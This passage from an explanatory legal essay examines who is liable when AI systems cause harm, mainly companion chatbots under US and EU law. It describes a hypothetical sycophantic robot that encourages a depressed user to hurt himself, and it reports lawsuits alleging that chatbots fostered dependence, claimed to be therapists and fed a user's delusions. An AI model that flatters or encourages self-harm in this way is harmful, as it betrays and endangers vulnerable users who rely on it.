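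Mandatory logs would help answer the widow's question about why her family died. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit its last pictures and its confidence score for the target before impact. The enemy may jam the transmission, and the army that holds the log may keep it secret. A log might also show only that the software had identified a gun with 96% confidence, which explains very little.

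Engineers could learn more if the army also had to keep an exact copy of the software. They could run it on the saved picture, then run it again with the auger removed to see whether the munition would still have attacked. If it wouldn't, the widow would have her explanation, and the company could find every other munition with the same fault. This would be harder with a weapon that keeps learning in use, because the army would need to save a new copy whenever the software changed. An outside investigator would need access to the log and the software, or the widow would have to take the army's word for the result.

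## Who answers when a companion harms its user?

Owen, a hypothetical 20-year-old in California, has been depressed since he left university. He owns a small talking robot. One company made its body, another runs the app that gives it a character and stores what he tells it, and a third supplies the language model that writes the replies. For three weeks Owen tells the robot that he wants to hurt himself. It replies that nobody else understands him, and one night it tells him that hurting himself makes sense. He injures himself badly and spends six weeks in hospital.

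Nobody at the three companies wanted this harm, just as nobody wanted the attack on the farm truck. The app's operator had trained the model on users' ratings, and it had become sycophantic. But Owen starts in a better position than the farmer's widow because he knows which companies to sue, they do business where he lives, and the operator probably has a record of every conversation.

### Is a companion a product?

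The best-known American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, along with its two founders and Google, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's chatbots, mostly ones that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and had withdrawn from his family. Another chatbot he used claimed to be a licensed therapist. His real therapist didn't know about the app, she said, and blamed his troubles on social media.

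The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so she did not decide whether the app harmed Sewell.

Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, which requires a claimant to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts generally don't count ideas or words as products, and they have rejected such claims against the makers of video games and of Dungeons & Dragons. Conway let Garcia bring product claims over alleged defects in the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems and its characters' human mannerisms,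 but not over the ideas or expressions in the chats.

Owen's claim is hard to place on either side of this line. The reply that agreed with him consists of words, so a product claim about that reply alone would probably fail. But the operator chose to reward replies that users liked, and Owen could argue that this design made a harmful reply likely. The operator would answer that a tendency to agree is only a pattern in the words, and that Owen is really complaining about what the chatbot wrote.

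The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output is speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why a language model's text expresses anything. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Readers may well have a right to read something no person wrote, but that right is a poor defence to a complaint that an app has no button for reporting a dangerous conversation.

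Conway also had to decide whether the company owed Sewell a duty of care. A defendant in Florida ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone from harming himself unless it has taken him into custody, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. But anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care to reduce it. Conway held that the allegations met this test because they described a company that released the app knowing its dangers. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because their conduct wasn't aimed at her.

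The case never reached a jury. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). The Florida filing described a "mediated settlement in principle", according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, and the courts still had to approve the agreements. The parties didn't disclose the terms.

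A settlement can help a family far sooner than a trial would, but it leaves the legal questions undecided. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed it. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). In October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing in another Florida case that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

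### The model's supplier and the robot's maker

Garcia's claims against Google suggest how Owen might bring a claim against the company that supplied the model. Florida law makes a component's supplier liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had built its model with Google's technology and couldn't have run it without Google's computers. Conway thought this was enough for the claim to continue. An allegation that Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to Google's wouldn't have been enough.

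Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires proof that Google actually knew the product was defective and gave substantial help. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that the two founders had developed at Google before they left to start the company.

The supplier in Owen's case may have sold the same model to thousands of businesses without knowing what each would do with it. If the supplier delivered a model that refused to encourage self-harm, and the operator trained it to stop refusing, the operator is the natural defendant. Owen has a better claim against the supplier if the model already flattered people when it was delivered, or if the supplier's engineers helped the operator make it more affectionate.

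The maker of the body has the easiest defence, because the motors and speaker worked. Owen would have to show that the body was defective or that its maker helped design the companion as a whole. If the maker's engineers made the robot droop and whimper whenever he moved to switch it off, he could compare this with the human mannerisms Garcia complained about.

### California's companion law

Owen can rely on SB 243, California's law on crisis protocols, as well as general product law. SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service, most video game characters, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT arguably falls within the law because many people use it for company.

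The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, and it must publish the details of that protocol. It must remind known minors to take breaks, and it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from sending them sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

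A person who suffers an injury because an operator broke these rules can sue. The court can order the operator to comply and award the claimant legal costs plus either actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If Owen's injury cost him $180,000, he would claim that. A user with small losses would claim the $1,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If the chatbot sent 60 harmful messages over 20 days, the user might get $60,000, $20,000 or $1,000, depending on whether the court counts messages, days or the one missing protocol.

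Owen would certainly have a claim if the operator had no protocol and a working one would have prevented his injury. If the operator had one but the software failed to recognise what he meant, the operator would argue that it had maintained a protocol, as the law requires, and that no software catches everything. Owen would argue that a protocol that let the robot encourage him for three weeks wasn't one "for preventing" such content. A court could accept either reading, but the law would protect users much less under the operator's.

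Another California law, AB 316, took effect at the same time as SB 243. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This prevents a defendant from using Matthias's responsibility gap as a legal defence, though companies can still deny causation or blame somebody else. Legislators only had to decide that the AI's independence shouldn't count against Owen in a dispute with the companies, and didn't have to show that anyone could have controlled each reply.

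### Raine v. OpenAI and the problem of causation

Proving that a chatbot caused an injury is likely to be harder than finding a law it broke. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 on claims including wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him instructions.

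OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it, that people around him had ignored his requests for help, and that a medicine had made him worse. OpenAI also says his parents quoted his chats selectively. The full logs it relies on for these claims are under seal.

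No court has tested either account at trial. In February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Joint management avoids repeating work, but it can delay the family that sued first. The judge also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a trial judge. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge approved the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

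Some invented figures show why causation is difficult even if a companion does a great deal of harm. Suppose 100,000 distressed people use one. Without it, 3% would injure themselves within a year, and with it 4% do. If it never prevents an injury, it causes 1,000 of the 4,000 injuries. The probability that it caused any particular one is

(4% − 3%) / 4% = 25%.

American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If these statistics were their only evidence, all 4,000 people would lose, including the 1,000 whom the companion injured. The average claimant could win only if the companion more than doubled the risk, to above 6%.

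Conversations can provide better evidence than averages. If Owen wrote on the last night that he was about to ring his sister, and the robot persuaded him not to, a jury might well conclude that he would otherwise have been safe. If he had harmed himself twice before he bought the robot, the operator would use that against him. The same log can help both sides, so a court needs all of it.

### What the user agreed to

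OpenAI also relies on its terms of service. It argues that Adam broke their ban on asking for advice about suicide or self-harm, and that they warn users not to treat its output as their only source of truth. A company can fairly set rules for its product, and a user who hides his purpose to trick a chatbot into helping him weakens his own position. But companies can expect distressed users to say openly that they are distressed. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, made a similar point when he said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

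Terms of service can still hinder claimants by limiting what a company has to pay or by sending disputes to a private arbitrator, who sets no precedent. They work less well against children, who can often cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled, on Sewell's behalf, any contract he might have made.

They also don't bind people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court and his estate sued in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers because the causes of the two deaths might differ, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

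Adams is the closest equivalent to the farmer, because her estate blames her death on a system that someone else was using. Her estate can at least bring a claim, but because a person killed her, the company has another defence. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI told a court in November that it shouldn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

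### What the state owes

The state sent the weapon in the farm-truck case, but in Owen's case it is mainly an enforcer, and he probably can't sue it for failing to regulate companions well. He would have a better argument if a public agency had given him the robot. New York's Office for the Aging, for example, has given companion robots to hundreds of older people. An agency that does this should check how the robot responds to someone in distress, though laws that protect governments from lawsuits might limit what it would have to pay for any harm.

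Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

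A state can often prove that a company misled customers without proving that the product injured a particular person. State suits are therefore useful when statistics show widespread harm but no individual can win a case. The drawback for Owen is that the penalties usually go to the state, so a suit might make the next companion safer without paying for his treatment.

### The European route

If Owen lived in Ireland and bought a newly marketed robot in 2027, he could use the European Union's Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server. The main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Owen wouldn't have to argue that an app is a product, as Garcia did,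 and American free-speech law wouldn't apply.

The directive also makes more of the companies liable. The firm that sells the finished robot under its own name is liable for defects in the whole product, including software that it built in or authorised another company to supply. The maker of the body therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that the motors worked. The maker of a defective component, which could be the language model, is liable as well. Owen can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

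He would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once he presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided he shows that they are likely. Companies can challenge these presumptions. In the example above, a claimant with a 25% probability of causation would probably still lose.

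The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Owen could claim for depression if a doctor had diagnosed it, but not for feeling betrayed. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, though a court may reduce the award if the user was partly at fault.

A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence protects companies in roughly the situation Matthias worried about. It would be hard to use for sycophancy, because OpenAI described that problem publicly in 2025.

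### Where civilian law stops

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, focuses more on preventing harm than on compensating victims. It bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits a weakness such as age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. It doesn't give victims a right to damages, but a breach could help Owen show that his robot was defective under the directive.

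The Act doesn't apply to AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever makes or uses them. Its drafters explained that member states are responsible for their own defence and that international law is the better framework for military AI. The exclusion depends on what people use a system for, not how dangerous it is. It plainly covers the munition that hit the farm truck. A companion sold to the public stays under the Act even if soldiers buy it too. A version that an army commissioned solely to counsel its own troops might fall outside the Act, although a lonely soldier could be as vulnerable as Owen.

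The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent exclusion, so it might cover a European soldier whose defective munition exploded during training at home. It would probably not help the farmer's widow, because she would need a European court to accept a claim about deaths on a foreign battlefield and to apply European product law there. SB 243 covers only companions, so it would not help her either.

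The table compares Owen's position with hers, assuming that an American company made the munition for the American military.

| | Owen in California | Owen in Ireland | The farmer's widow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can claim** | Owen, or his family if he had died | The same | The widow; her government could also bring an international claim |
| **Against whom** | The operator, and perhaps the model's supplier or the robot's maker | The robot's maker, the makers of defective software, or an importer | The munition's maker; immunity blocks most claims against the state |
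| **Which court** | A state or federal court | An Irish court | An American court for the company; perhaps none for the state |
| **What evidence** | His chats, and company files that the court orders the operator to produce | The same, with presumptions if a company withholds evidence | Images and software, which the army may keep secret or the explosion may have destroyed |
| **Main difficulty** | Causation, and the defence that output is speech | Causation, under rules that courts have yet to interpret | Secrecy, contractor immunity, and the rules on reasonable mistakes |

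She can prove causation more easily than Owen can. Nobody would seriously dispute that the munition killed her family, whereas he has to prove what he would have done without the robot. Her difficulty is finding a court that can hold somebody liable.

A claimant also needs a defendant who can pay. The United States can afford to compensate the widow even if no court orders it to, but a companion's operator may go bankrupt. Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The terms of its settlements with the families are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it had already paid them everything it owed.

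Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims usually wait behind lenders whose loans are secured by its assets. Suppose Owen wins $300,000 from an operator that owes unsecured creditors $100 million and has $10 million left to pay them. He would receive about $30,000. If the model's supplier is also liable for the full amount, he can collect the rest from it. He may therefore need his claim against the supplier to pay for his treatment, even though that claim looked the hardest to prove.
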